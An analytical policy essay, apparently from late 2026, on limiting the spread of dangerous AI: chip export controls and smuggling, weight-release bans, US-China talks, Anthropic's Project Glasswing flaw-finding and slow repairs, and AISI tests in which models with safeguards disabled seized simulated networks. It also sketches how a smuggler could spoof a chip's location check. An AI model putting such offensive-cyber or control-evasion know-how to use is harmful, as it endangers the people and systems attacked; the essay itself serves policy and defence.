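The pillars overlap on purpose, because a terrorist who can't buy chips might steal a finished model, and one who can't steal a model might open an account with the company that runs it. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to be secure against well-funded terrorists and ideological insiders, but not against the most capable states. They argue that security against those states would mean removing the many Chinese nationals who work at American AI companies, and that the United States would lose more than it gained.

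Hendrycks and colleagues think that advanced chips could be a chokepoint, as uranium has been. Chips seem necessary because the computation used to train a model correlates at more than 95% with its performance on standard tests. They are scarce because few companies can make them, and unlike algorithms or data, they are physical objects that officials can count and inspect. If small groups cannot get enough chips, one control could stop all of them.

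However, the correlation is weaker support than it looks, because it suggests that developers get better models by using more computation, but not that a particular dangerous ability will always require as much.

The case also depends on China, which could supply people whom the United States refuses. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that both governments would lose if terrorists could engineer a virus, so they could cooperate to prevent this while competing on everything else. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of self-preservation. After the Soviet collapse, the American Nunn–Lugar programme helped Russia secure its enriched uranium and chemical weapons, because an unguarded stockpile there threatened Americans too. If the United States secured its advanced chips in the same way, it might persuade China to secure its own.

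### What the instruments would demand

Export controls require a seller to obtain a licence before shipping certain chips abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues propose using these licences to track every high-end chip. A seller would name the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and trusted buyers could skip the licence if they reported each resale. Inspectors would visit data centres, tamper-evident cameras would monitor the chips between visits, and officials would confirm that owners had scrapped obsolete ones. This would require many more inspectors than the United States has now, and foreign governments willing to admit them.

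Chips could also report their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply takes t milliseconds, the distance to the chip is

d ≤ 300 × t / 2 kilometres.

For example, a chip moved from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing, about 4,300 kilometres away, would need at least about 29 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur. The smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but could not speed it up. Delays in real networks make the estimate less precise, but several servers together could place a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country.

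The chip would have to prove its identity with a secret key, and a smuggler who extracted the key could leave a cheap device in Kuala Lumpur to respond in the chip's place. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new authorisation. They think manufacturers could add such features by updating the chips' built-in software, and they expect the features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

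Licensing training runs would go further, by requiring developers to get official permission before training a model above a certain size. Officials would have to find every large data centre, set the threshold and judge each application. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that licensing developers would work, because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They prefer to presume developers partly liable if somebody uses their systems to cause great harm. But they also suggest chips that need authorisation before they switch to training or connect to more chips. This would be close to a licensing system built into the hardware, and whoever issued the authorisations could veto training in other countries. Governments that objected to an American veto would have a strong reason to buy Chinese chips.

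One proposal is an international ban on publishing the weights of models that match an expert virologist. It would still allow nearly all open models, which makes it easier to defend than a general ban. But every country with a capable developer would have to join, because once a model is published, anyone can get it. Developers would have to let somebody test their models before release, and some of the knowledge needed for good tests is classified. Further training can also add abilities, so a model might pass the test and later reach the banned level. And a ban based on virology would not cover a model like GLM-5.3, whose main danger is hacking.

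An agreement between governments to limit AI development would need verification. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary pause as unworkable because armies want the capabilities that would trigger a pause, and each side would suspect the other of cheating. They imagine AI inspectors that could read a rival's code on site and report only whether it broke the rules. An article in AI Frontiers argues that the United States and China could verify an agreement without futuristic technology, by giving auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. Either plan would require both governments to open some of their most valuable secrets to inspection, and auditors at known companies could miss a secret military project.

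### American chip rules in 2026

The US government has both loosened and tightened its chip export controls this year. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, put this into effect in January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS used to presume that it would refuse such sales, and now decides case by case.

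Under conditions in the Federal Register, a company may ship to China at most half as many of these chips as it ships to American customers, and the buyer must screen remote users. The US government takes 25% of the proceeds, and Nvidia's newer, faster Blackwell chips remain off limits, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips.

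BIS has tried to close routes around the controls. In May it confirmed that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for the most advanced chips wherever the company is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that before that, an enforcement gap may have let Chinese firms buy Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months, though administration officials disputed whether the gap had existed.

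On 16 November BIS issued an interim rule about renting chips, a practice that lets a Chinese company use banned hardware without importing it. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. If the data centre won't say who its customers are, BIS will presume the supplier knew it would serve such companies. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days to get a licence.

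Suppliers also need a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. The rule exempts some American companies in those countries, and computing power that runs only commercial recommendation systems.

The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have sorted countries into tiers and controlled exports of some model weights. BIS had never enforced the Diffusion Rule.

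The limit on rented computing power equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. A company could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 within that limit, though it is very little for serving millions of users. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 operations. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so 750 of them running at 35% of that speed would take about five months. A developer might also rent from several unconnected data centres and stay below the limit at each.

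Much will depend on how officials use their discretion, since BIS will decide applications under the new rule case by case too. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of BIS pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

### What the chip controls have achieved

Smugglers have moved chips on a large scale. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power) diverted or missing by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Allowing for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI estimates a median of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all China's computing power. The think tank CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated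 that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the difference, though the figures alone can't prove it.

China's own chip industry has not made up for the restrictions. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory chips. The Hudson Institute, a think tank that favours the controls, says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. If the United States sold China its best chips freely, Chinese developers would surely have far more computing power.

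Chinese companies still have access to a good deal of computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, including chips that companies rent abroad. That is about 14% of the 20 million that the leading chip designers have sold worldwide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts China's share at 5% at the end of 2025, but it counts only chips that Chinese companies own and leaves out smuggled ones. Much of China's access therefore comes through renting and smuggling, the routes that BIS is now trying to close.

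Chinese developers have also trained models on chips that they could not legally import. In November, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported evidence of this from the models' published weights. Before training, a computer fills a model with random numbers. Their order depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has, and traces of them survive training. Nvidia's older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, have 132 cores, while the Blackwell versions have 148 or 152. The researchers searched for the chip layout and starting number that best reproduced the traces in each model.

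Six models matched Blackwell chips, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The matches were far too close to be chance, and the method was right for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. It identifies only the chips on which a developer started a model, though. That suggests the developer also trained the model on those chips, but it can't show where the chips were, whether the developer bought or rented them, or whether anyone broke the law.

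The report estimates that training Kimi K3 took 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months. Even if each counts as three H100s, 3,000 of them equal only 9,000 H100s, or about 1.4% of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips. If customs officers had caught 90% of the smuggling, the remaining 66,000 H100-equivalents would still have been enough for seven such training runs at once. Enforcement can therefore improve greatly without preventing any particular model. It would do more to limit how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve, because those uses don't require a fixed number of chips.

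Some developers needed no Blackwell chips. The newest readable GLM models, from Z.ai, matched Hopper chips, though the method can't show whether these were versions Nvidia could sell to China. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 entirely on another kind of specialised AI chip, and Unemployment Labs found no trace of Nvidia hardware in the model.

Under these controls, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have stayed about three to ten months behind the leading closed ones. This is strong evidence that the controls have not kept China from building advanced AI, but weaker evidence that they have had no effect. Chinese companies might have caught up or published much stronger models if they had been able to buy chips freely. Distillation may also have let them do more with fewer chips.

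### Counting chips as they become less necessary

Toner's thought experiment about a bomb that needs less and less uranium illustrates the main difficulty with stopping terrorists and other small groups. As the required amount falls, inspectors would intrude on more people and still catch fewer of the dangerous ones.

A rough calculation shows how fast this would happen with chips. OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4. Doing that in 90 days would take about 7,700 H100 chips running at 35% of their top speed. The table shows how many chips the same level of ability would require in later years if the computation needed fell threefold, sixfold or sixteenfold a year, three of the estimates from research on how fast it is falling.

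| Years after the first model | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Sixteenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,700 | 7,700 | 7,700 |
| 1 | 2,570 | 1,280 | 480 |
| 2 | 860 | 210 | 30 |
| 3 | 290 | 36 | 2 |
| 4 | 95 | 6 | Fewer than 1 |

Officials can find a buyer of 7,700 chips without bothering many other people. If they had to follow every purchase of 36, they would be watching almost every honest company, and once six are enough, they would have to watch hobbyists and university departments too. Even at the slowest rate, the number of chips needed falls below a hundred in four years. The table does not account for failed experiments or the difficulty of collecting data, so a real group would need more chips or more time, but the number needed would still fall.

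Better chips make the problem worse because each one does more computation. A rule that counts computing power instead of chips can account for this, but not for better training methods.

### How far state power would have to grow

Kapoor and Narayanan also expect controls to become more intrusive, but they worry most about the powers a government would acquire in the process. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that haven't happened, restricts people who aren't responsible for them, and bypasses normal democratic procedure. They consider export controls fairly modest by this standard, but they argue that such controls do little to keep dangerous abilities from the public, who can download open models or sign up for hosted ones. A government that wanted to keep those abilities from the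 public would have to restrict both, through licences that gave it continuing authority over what companies may release.

They then ask how far advocates would go, such as whether they would require approval for each new model or restrict where researchers may travel. An advocate who can't name a limit should expect the demands to grow as the technology improves.

Hendrycks and colleagues name some limits. They would ban open release only for models with very high skill in virology, they doubt the value of licensing developers, and they oppose driving out Chinese researchers. So the charge that advocates won't say where they would stop applies less to them than to people who call for nonproliferation in general. But their aim of keeping AI chips from terrorists has no such limit, because the number of chips needed to pose a threat keeps falling.

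Kapoor and Narayanan give mixed historical examples. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein's first draft of a bill would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version Congress passed applied only to people who knowingly helped a crime. The US government also eventually relaxed its encryption controls. But terrorism after the invention of dynamite led to lasting growth in government surveillance. These cases show that governments can keep emergency powers, but courts and legislatures sometimes limit them.

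Their argument that denial gains only a few months needs a qualification, because the lag was measured while several well-funded companies were publishing their weights freely. It shows how little protection closed models give under present policy, not how much time a ban on publication would gain. If nobody published, a small group that couldn't steal a model would probably have to wait years for one. A few months is a fairer estimate for a rival government, which could build its own model.

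Kapoor and Narayanan also call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made training much cheaper could undo it, and the damage would be greater if governments had neglected other defences. AI Frontiers adds that export controls give a country that can't buy chips more reason to develop its own. China has done so, though Huawei's small share suggests that developing chips takes much longer than copying a model.

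### Controls aimed at the frontier

Toner thinks chip controls are useless for stopping somebody from putting eight chips together in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many organisations can build clusters of hundreds of thousands. Because the leading developers keep using more chips, the same rule can get better at limiting large clusters even as it gets worse at stopping small ones. If the worst danger comes from losing control of the most capable systems, chip controls may be more useful than the argument about terrorists suggests.

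Toner also suspects that part of the dispute is only about wording. When she presses advocates of nonproliferation, many say they want open releases delayed by a year or two, and that they worry at least as much about AI taking over as about terrorists. They talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable. She supports short delays too, and thinks these advocates would be more convincing if they said what they meant. Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception, because they clearly want to deny terrorists access indefinitely.

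Governments could also delay the spread by slowing the leaders. Let F be the date when a frontier developer first reaches a capability, and L the lag before anyone can download it. The public then gets it at

F + L.

Restricting chips or publication lengthens the lag (L), while slowing the frontier delays the date when the leading developers reach a capability (F). If they would reach a dangerous capability in January 2028 and the lag is eight months, anyone could download a model with that capability in September 2028. If they all agreed to reach it a year later and the lag stayed the same, anyone could download such a model in September 2029.

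The lag would probably shrink if only American companies slowed down. Chinese developers a few months behind could catch up within the year and become the frontier. They might progress more slowly without American models to learn from, but they would not have to stop. A slowdown therefore depends on China's cooperation much more than chip controls do.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

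In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to start what the Americans call a Super Intelligence Dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called the talks an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

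Its aims are to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and set up a direct channel for warning of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. None of these would limit chips, training or the release of weights. Shared tests could help with a later ban on publishing certain models, since both sides would first have to agree on how to identify those models.

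At their meeting in China in November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the US Treasury Secretary announced this in an interview and that no written statement included it. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. So the shared interest that Hendrycks and colleagues describe may be real, but it has not yet led either government to accept a restriction or an inspection.

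An agreement on AI would also face a commercial difficulty that the nuclear precedent did not. Neither superpower made much money by giving other countries nuclear weapons, but Chinese AI companies win users around the world by publishing their models, and American companies earn a great deal by selling chips and access. Banning the few models that could help a terrorist make a virus would cost the two countries little, but they would lose much of their market if they agreed to keep powerful AI from everyone else.

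### Rival states, companies and small groups

Chip controls probably can't stop China from building any particular kind of AI, because it has a weak chip industry of its own and enough smuggled, rented and legally bought chips for many training runs. The controls can limit how much AI China builds and runs, which matters in a long competition, provided Washington doesn't approve large chip sales to China. The January rule could permit the sale of a million H200s. Each has about the same computing power as an H100, so together they would exceed Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China through 2025.

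Smaller hostile states would find it harder to build such a model. A government with no chip industry would have to smuggle in thousands of chips, find people who could use them, and power a data centre that satellites could see. It might still succeed with a great power's help, as some countries did with missiles. But it has little need to try while it can download a model only months behind the frontier.

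Governments have more power over companies, because companies want investors, customers and a steady supply of chips. American law applies directly to the leading American developers. Chinese developers affect the rest of the world most when they decide whether to publish their weights. Only a handful of companies publish models near the frontier, so a government with authority over them could control releases much more easily than it could track millions of chips. The Chinese government has that authority over most of these companies. The American government can raise their costs, but it can't forbid them to publish.

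Chip controls do almost nothing directly against small groups. A criminal who wants to use a published model can rent the few chips he needs, and the November rule on rented chips doesn't affect him because it covers large amounts of computing power for companies in particular countries. His access depends on which models AI companies have released. A narrow ban on publishing the most dangerous models could keep those models from him for years, but only if China joined, and it wouldn't affect models people have already downloaded.

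## What a delay is worth if the spread cannot be stopped

A ban on publishing the most dangerous models, or a limit on chips, may only postpone the day when anyone can download such a model. How much the delay helps depends on how people use the extra time. For example, if criminals will soon have a model that finds software flaws, software companies can look for the same flaws first and fix them. If the companies do nothing, the same attacks will just happen later.

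### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer. It opens when people can clearly foresee that AI will soon have a particular dangerous ability, and it closes when models with that ability are widely available. Suppose the forecast comes W months before a frontier developer first achieves the ability, and anyone can download an equivalent model L months after that. The buffer then lasts

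W + L months.

Toner wants to lengthen both parts. Better forecasts would increase W, so she praises AI companies for running trials that measure how much their models help people make biological weapons. Keeping new frontier models private for a time increases L.

Forecasts can come too early as well as too late. Toner thought the buffer had already opened for the ability to help novices create known biological threats, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of it. In the later laboratory trial, novices with AI did no better on the main outcome than novices without it. An early warning is better than a late one, but officials who have heard several early ones may stop acting on them.

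Suppose people get three months' warning of a new hacking ability and the lag is four to seven months, as AISI measured for hacking tasks. The buffer is then seven to ten months. That is long enough to fix many software flaws, since a programmer can often write a patch within weeks. It is probably too short for a hospital that has to find the money for new systems, check that they work with its medical equipment, and replace machines whose makers no longer update them. It is also too short to build new vaccine factories.

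Defenders can do different things in the two parts of the buffer. During the three months of warning, nobody has the new model, so defenders can only train staff, make plans and install updates that already exist. During the lag, they can use the model itself to look for flaws, but only if its developer gives them access.

Toner doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. Somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without any new release. This worry is realistic, given how much GLM-5.3 gained from post-training alone. AI might also advance so fast that several new threats arrive at once, along with economic and political turmoil, and Toner is pessimistic about our chances in that case.

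### Where society can interrupt an attack

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to decide what to do with the time gained by a delay. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while taking as given what AI can do and who has it. The paper compares this to climate policy, in which governments try to cut emissions but also build defences against the warming that happens anyway.

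In this framework, a developer first creates a capability, which then spreads to various users. Somebody uses it in a harmful or risky way, causing an initial harm that leads to a wider impact. Safeguards and export controls act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the later ones, where society can avoid the harmful use, defend against the initial harm, or remedy its effects.

One of their examples is a criminal who uses a chatbot to write spear-phishing emails, fraudulent messages tailored to particular people. He plans to send them to the staff of an arms manufacturer to get secret weapon designs. The company can make this harder by keeping employees' names and contact details private, and the police can deter him with a credible threat of punishment. If he sends the emails anyway, staff training and software that flags suspicious messages make them less likely to work. The company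 can also let only a few people open the designs, and only with a colleague's approval.

Even if the criminal gets the designs and sells them to a foreign government, the damage can still be limited. The company may have put false documents on its servers, so the buyer can't be sure which designs are real. The buyer will probably also need people with skills that the documents leave out, as the Soviet bomb-makers did. The company's government can give such people good reasons not to work abroad.

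Measures at different steps multiply one another's effect. If criminals make A attempts a year, a share s of them succeed, and each success does damage D, the expected damage is

A × s × D.

For example, 1,000 attempts a year with a 2% success rate and $5 million of damage per success come to $100 million of damage a year. Halving any one of the three numbers saves $50 million, and halving all three reduces the total to $12.5 million. Several mediocre defences can therefore be as good as one excellent defence, if they don't all fail for the same reason. This is less reassuring if one success could kill millions of people, because even a small remaining chance of that is unacceptable.

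Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as society's capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they work. They admit this can be very slow. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, but an adaptation buffer for AI may last less than a year.

### Who got Claude Mythos Preview early

Anthropic deliberately created a buffer in April 2026 by withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public and giving it to selected defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, whose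 code anyone may read and reuse.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in June, including some in power, water and healthcare. Roughly 200 organisations then had access, but Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need tools of this quality. In October it merged the project into a broader programme that security teams can apply to join, with three levels of access.

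Outsiders disagreed about Project Glasswing. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted the reason for holding the model back. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, worried about everyone left out of the project and argued that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks (Quartz, 2026).

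### What defenders found and what they repaired

In an update on 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. By October, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Anthropic was reporting at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds verified between April and July, based on a survey of some of its partners. Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher. Nobody outside can check this, because most partners haven't published what they found.

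Some of the early results are easier to believe. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The maintainers have fixed both flaws. Mozilla has publicly credited Mythos, and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

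In April, AISI independently found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack called The Last Ones. This weakens Schneier's claim that the model was nothing special, but only slightly, because the test measured how well it could attack a small, weakly defended network, not how many unknown flaws it could find in real software.

The record on repairs is worse, at least for open-source software, where Anthropic searched for the flaws itself. By 22 May it had told maintainers about an estimated 530 flaws of high or critical severity, of which they had fixed 75. A typical repair took two weeks. Many maintainers are volunteers, and several asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

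By November the gap had grown much wider. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity counts just 15 new repairs in Anthropic's public ledger since early September, while total findings rose by almost 12,000. He considers the project a staggering failure. His criticism and Anthropic's defence rely on numbers that measure different things.

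| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 129,000 | Flaws that partners say they verified, April to July | Anthropic's survey of some partners |
| 37,966 | Possible flaws that Claude reported in open-source software, before anyone checked them | Anthropic |
| 5,276 | Entries in Anthropic's public ledger, without duplicates and withdrawn reports | VulnCheck, from the ledger |
| 442 | Flaws in the standard public catalogue that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic | VulnCheck, from public records |
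| 217 | Flaws that the ledger marks as fixed | Anthropic |

The 217 repairs are about 4% of the roughly 5,080 ledger entries that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Dividing them by all 37,966 findings gives 0.6%, but that isn't a repair rate, because Anthropic (2026) counts every unchecked guess by Claude as a finding. Even 4% may be too low. Garrity suspects that an error in the ledger inflates the number of reported flaws, and he found twice as many catalogued flaws as the ledger lists repairs.

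Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a flaw that matches another of its own findings, so the growing number of duplicates doesn't show that other people are finding the flaws first, as Garrity suggests. He also points out that attackers have used only two of the 442 flaws, but that could mean either that the flaws were never very dangerous or that defenders fixed them in time.

He is right that finding flaws has moved much faster than fixing them, and Anthropic agrees. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by October the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. Anthropic therefore began letting maintainers scan their own projects and sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them.

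This shifts the checking to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and had examined 34 by early November. Nineteen described no real vulnerability, six were minor, and he had not yet decided about the other nine. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings prove to be real, but that figure covers only findings that outside security firms have reviewed, and it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers choose not to fix.

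Companies that fix their own code can move faster. Customers of a Claude security tool that ran on the less capable Opus 4.7 fixed more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, by Anthropic's count. The size of the repair problem therefore depends heavily on who is responsible for the software and whether anyone pays them to maintain it.

### When others caught up, and who was still exposed

OpenAI soon had this ability too. Its GPT-5.5 made a similarly large advance in April. In October OpenAI used an unreleased model to search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that in one run the model produced 948 working ways for an ordinary user of a standard Linux computer to take full control of it. Each cost about $1,279 in computing. OpenAI said it was reporting the flaws and submitting fixes,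 starting with the most serious.

By December, OpenAI's models could also get past much stronger defences than those in AISI's April test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took control of its research section in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

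AISI tested the models with their safeguards disabled, so members of the public could not have got the same attack just by asking. No security staff were watching the network, an important Windows protection was switched off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but still called it a significant step up and advised organisations to reconsider their risks.

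Open-weight models have been slower to catch up. Kimi K3 was still well behind at hacking in July, and Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3 don't include a direct comparison with Mythos Preview. So eight months after Anthropic's announcement, the buffer may still be in place against people who can only use models they download.

Many systems remained exposed in the meantime, even when a repair existed. An Anthropic researcher reported a flaw in the Linux kernel that an attacker could use over the internet without logging in. The kernel's developers released a four-line fix in mid-October, but on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the most widely used versions of Linux, had still not passed it on to their users. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers that accepted the kind of connection Claude had used to demonstrate the attack, and saw signs that somebody was already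 searching for vulnerable ones. Hackaday had seen no mass attack by early November.

Publishing a repair shows attackers where the flaw is, so faster discovery can make things worse for people who are slow to update. Lambert writes that a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in late October became known as "Black October". He cites a report that cyberattack responders were under strain, but he takes this as a sign that the system is working, because more people are now trying to fix the internet's software.

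### The case for resilience

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments should put more effort into resilience than into restricting AI. Resilience helps against an attack no matter who built the attacker's model, and even if the attacker used no AI. They would extend AI-assisted security testing to schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, and pay independent experts to look for flaws in more than technology companies' products.

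Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that society can absorb AI models much as it absorbed the automated tools that programmers already use to find vulnerabilities. A fuzzer, for example, feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and records which ones make it crash. Such tools have long found flaws on a scale that no person could match, and anyone could download them. Yet they became mainly tools for defenders, who paid for much of their development and had better access to the systems they were testing.

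They admit that earlier transitions were painful. When the internet was new, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines, and worms that spread by themselves did billions of dollars of damage. Software makers responded by improving browsers, operating systems and testing, and they got better at distributing fixes. Governments didn't respond by restricting access to computers.

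AI differs from fuzzers in ways that make the precedent less comforting. A fuzzer usually reports a crash, and a skilled person still has to work out whether it is dangerous and how to exploit it. Mythos Preview could do much of that work itself, and it found the FFmpeg flaw after automated tests had missed it. An attacker needs less skill with such a model than with a fuzzer. Defenders save labour too, but so far much more in finding flaws than in getting repairs onto people's computers.

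The precedent supports the view that wide access can help defenders. Software makers can test a program before they sell it, and they can read code that outsiders can't see. That advantage is smaller for open-source software, which attackers can read just as easily, and it doesn't help a school that has nobody to install updates.

Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why governments have invested so little in resilience. To build it, a government has to pass laws, find money, and get many agencies, companies and local authorities to cooperate, and they think the US federal government is bad at this. Restricting a few AI companies is easier because the president can often act alone and the companies bear most of the cost. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens their proposal. If the United States can't carry out ordinary policy well, it may fail at resilience for the same reasons, and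 it would have neither good defences nor restrictions.

### Why biology may favour the attacker

A biological attack may leave defenders much worse off than a cyberattack. A software company can write one repair and copy it to millions of computers. To protect people from a new disease, scientists have to identify it, develop and test a vaccine, and manufacture enough doses, while the infection spreads by itself. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was exceptionally fast, but more than a million people had already died. Even a ten-month adaptation buffer would have been too short to get those vaccines developed and authorised.

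Kapoor and Narayanan reply that attackers need materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Without restricting AI, governments could make these harder to get, for instance by tracking dangerous materials and requiring companies that make DNA to check their orders for sequences from dangerous organisms. They could also ask trusted experts to try to get past these controls using AI, then close the gaps the experts find.

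Screening DNA orders is itself a safeguard, however, so it stops an attacker only if every company that could fill the order takes part. It may still work better than a safeguard on an AI model, because a DNA company has to ship a physical product and can't be copied like a file. This advantage could weaken if better laboratory equipment lets small groups make the DNA themselves.

Some defences don't depend on knowing which disease is coming. Toner mentions stockpiles of protective equipment, better outbreak detection, and medicines that work against many viruses. Stockpiles probably suit a short buffer best, since a government can buy masks within months. New medicines take years of research, so governments would have to start on them long before anyone could forecast a particular threat.

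This uncertainty about biology supports a mixed policy. Where defenders can prepare quickly, a few months' delay may be enough, and a long restriction would hurt many honest users. Where they can't, each extra year before a dangerous capability spreads is worth much more. This is the best argument for narrow limits on models that could help someone start a pandemic.

### Whether stronger safeguarded systems could contain weaker ones

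If the leading companies keep their safeguards and stay ahead, their models might protect people from models without safeguards. Defenders with this year's best model could find the flaws that criminals will be able to find with a downloaded model next year. Bernardi and colleagues therefore recommend that governments encourage companies to build defensive AI and give defenders access to it. A defensive system could also detect attacks as they happen. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) points out that banks already use AI to flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds, and proposes similar systems to detect intruders in power grids and dangerous orders at DNA companies.

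On this view, a model without safeguards isn't a disaster as long as it is never the strongest model. The leading companies also have far more computing power than a criminal gang, so they can run many copies of their models.

A small calculation shows why a better model is not enough. Suppose that a program has 300 flaws that attackers could find with an unsafeguarded model. Defenders with a stronger model find a share d of those flaws first, and they get repairs onto users' computers for a share r of the flaws they find. The attackers are then left with

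300 × (1 − d × r).

If the defenders' model finds 80% of 300 flaws but they repair only 10% of those, attackers can still use the other 276. A much better model that finds 95% would reduce this only to about 272. If the defenders keep the first model and repair 90% of what it finds, 84 flaws remain. These numbers are invented, but the slow repairs to open-source software suggest that repairing flaws is often the weak point, rather than finding them. An attacker may need only one of the remaining flaws, so defenders also need ways to notice and contain an intruder.

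Defenders must also be able to use the safeguarded model. Refusals and filters that stop criminals can also stop security staff, so Anthropic offers approved teams versions with fewer restrictions. If approval takes months, an unsafeguarded open model may be more useful to a small hospital than a much better closed one. Nouri adds that small utilities, schools and local governments will need tools that are already tested and easy to install. Defensive systems must resist tampering, because they would operate deep inside important networks and handle sensitive data.

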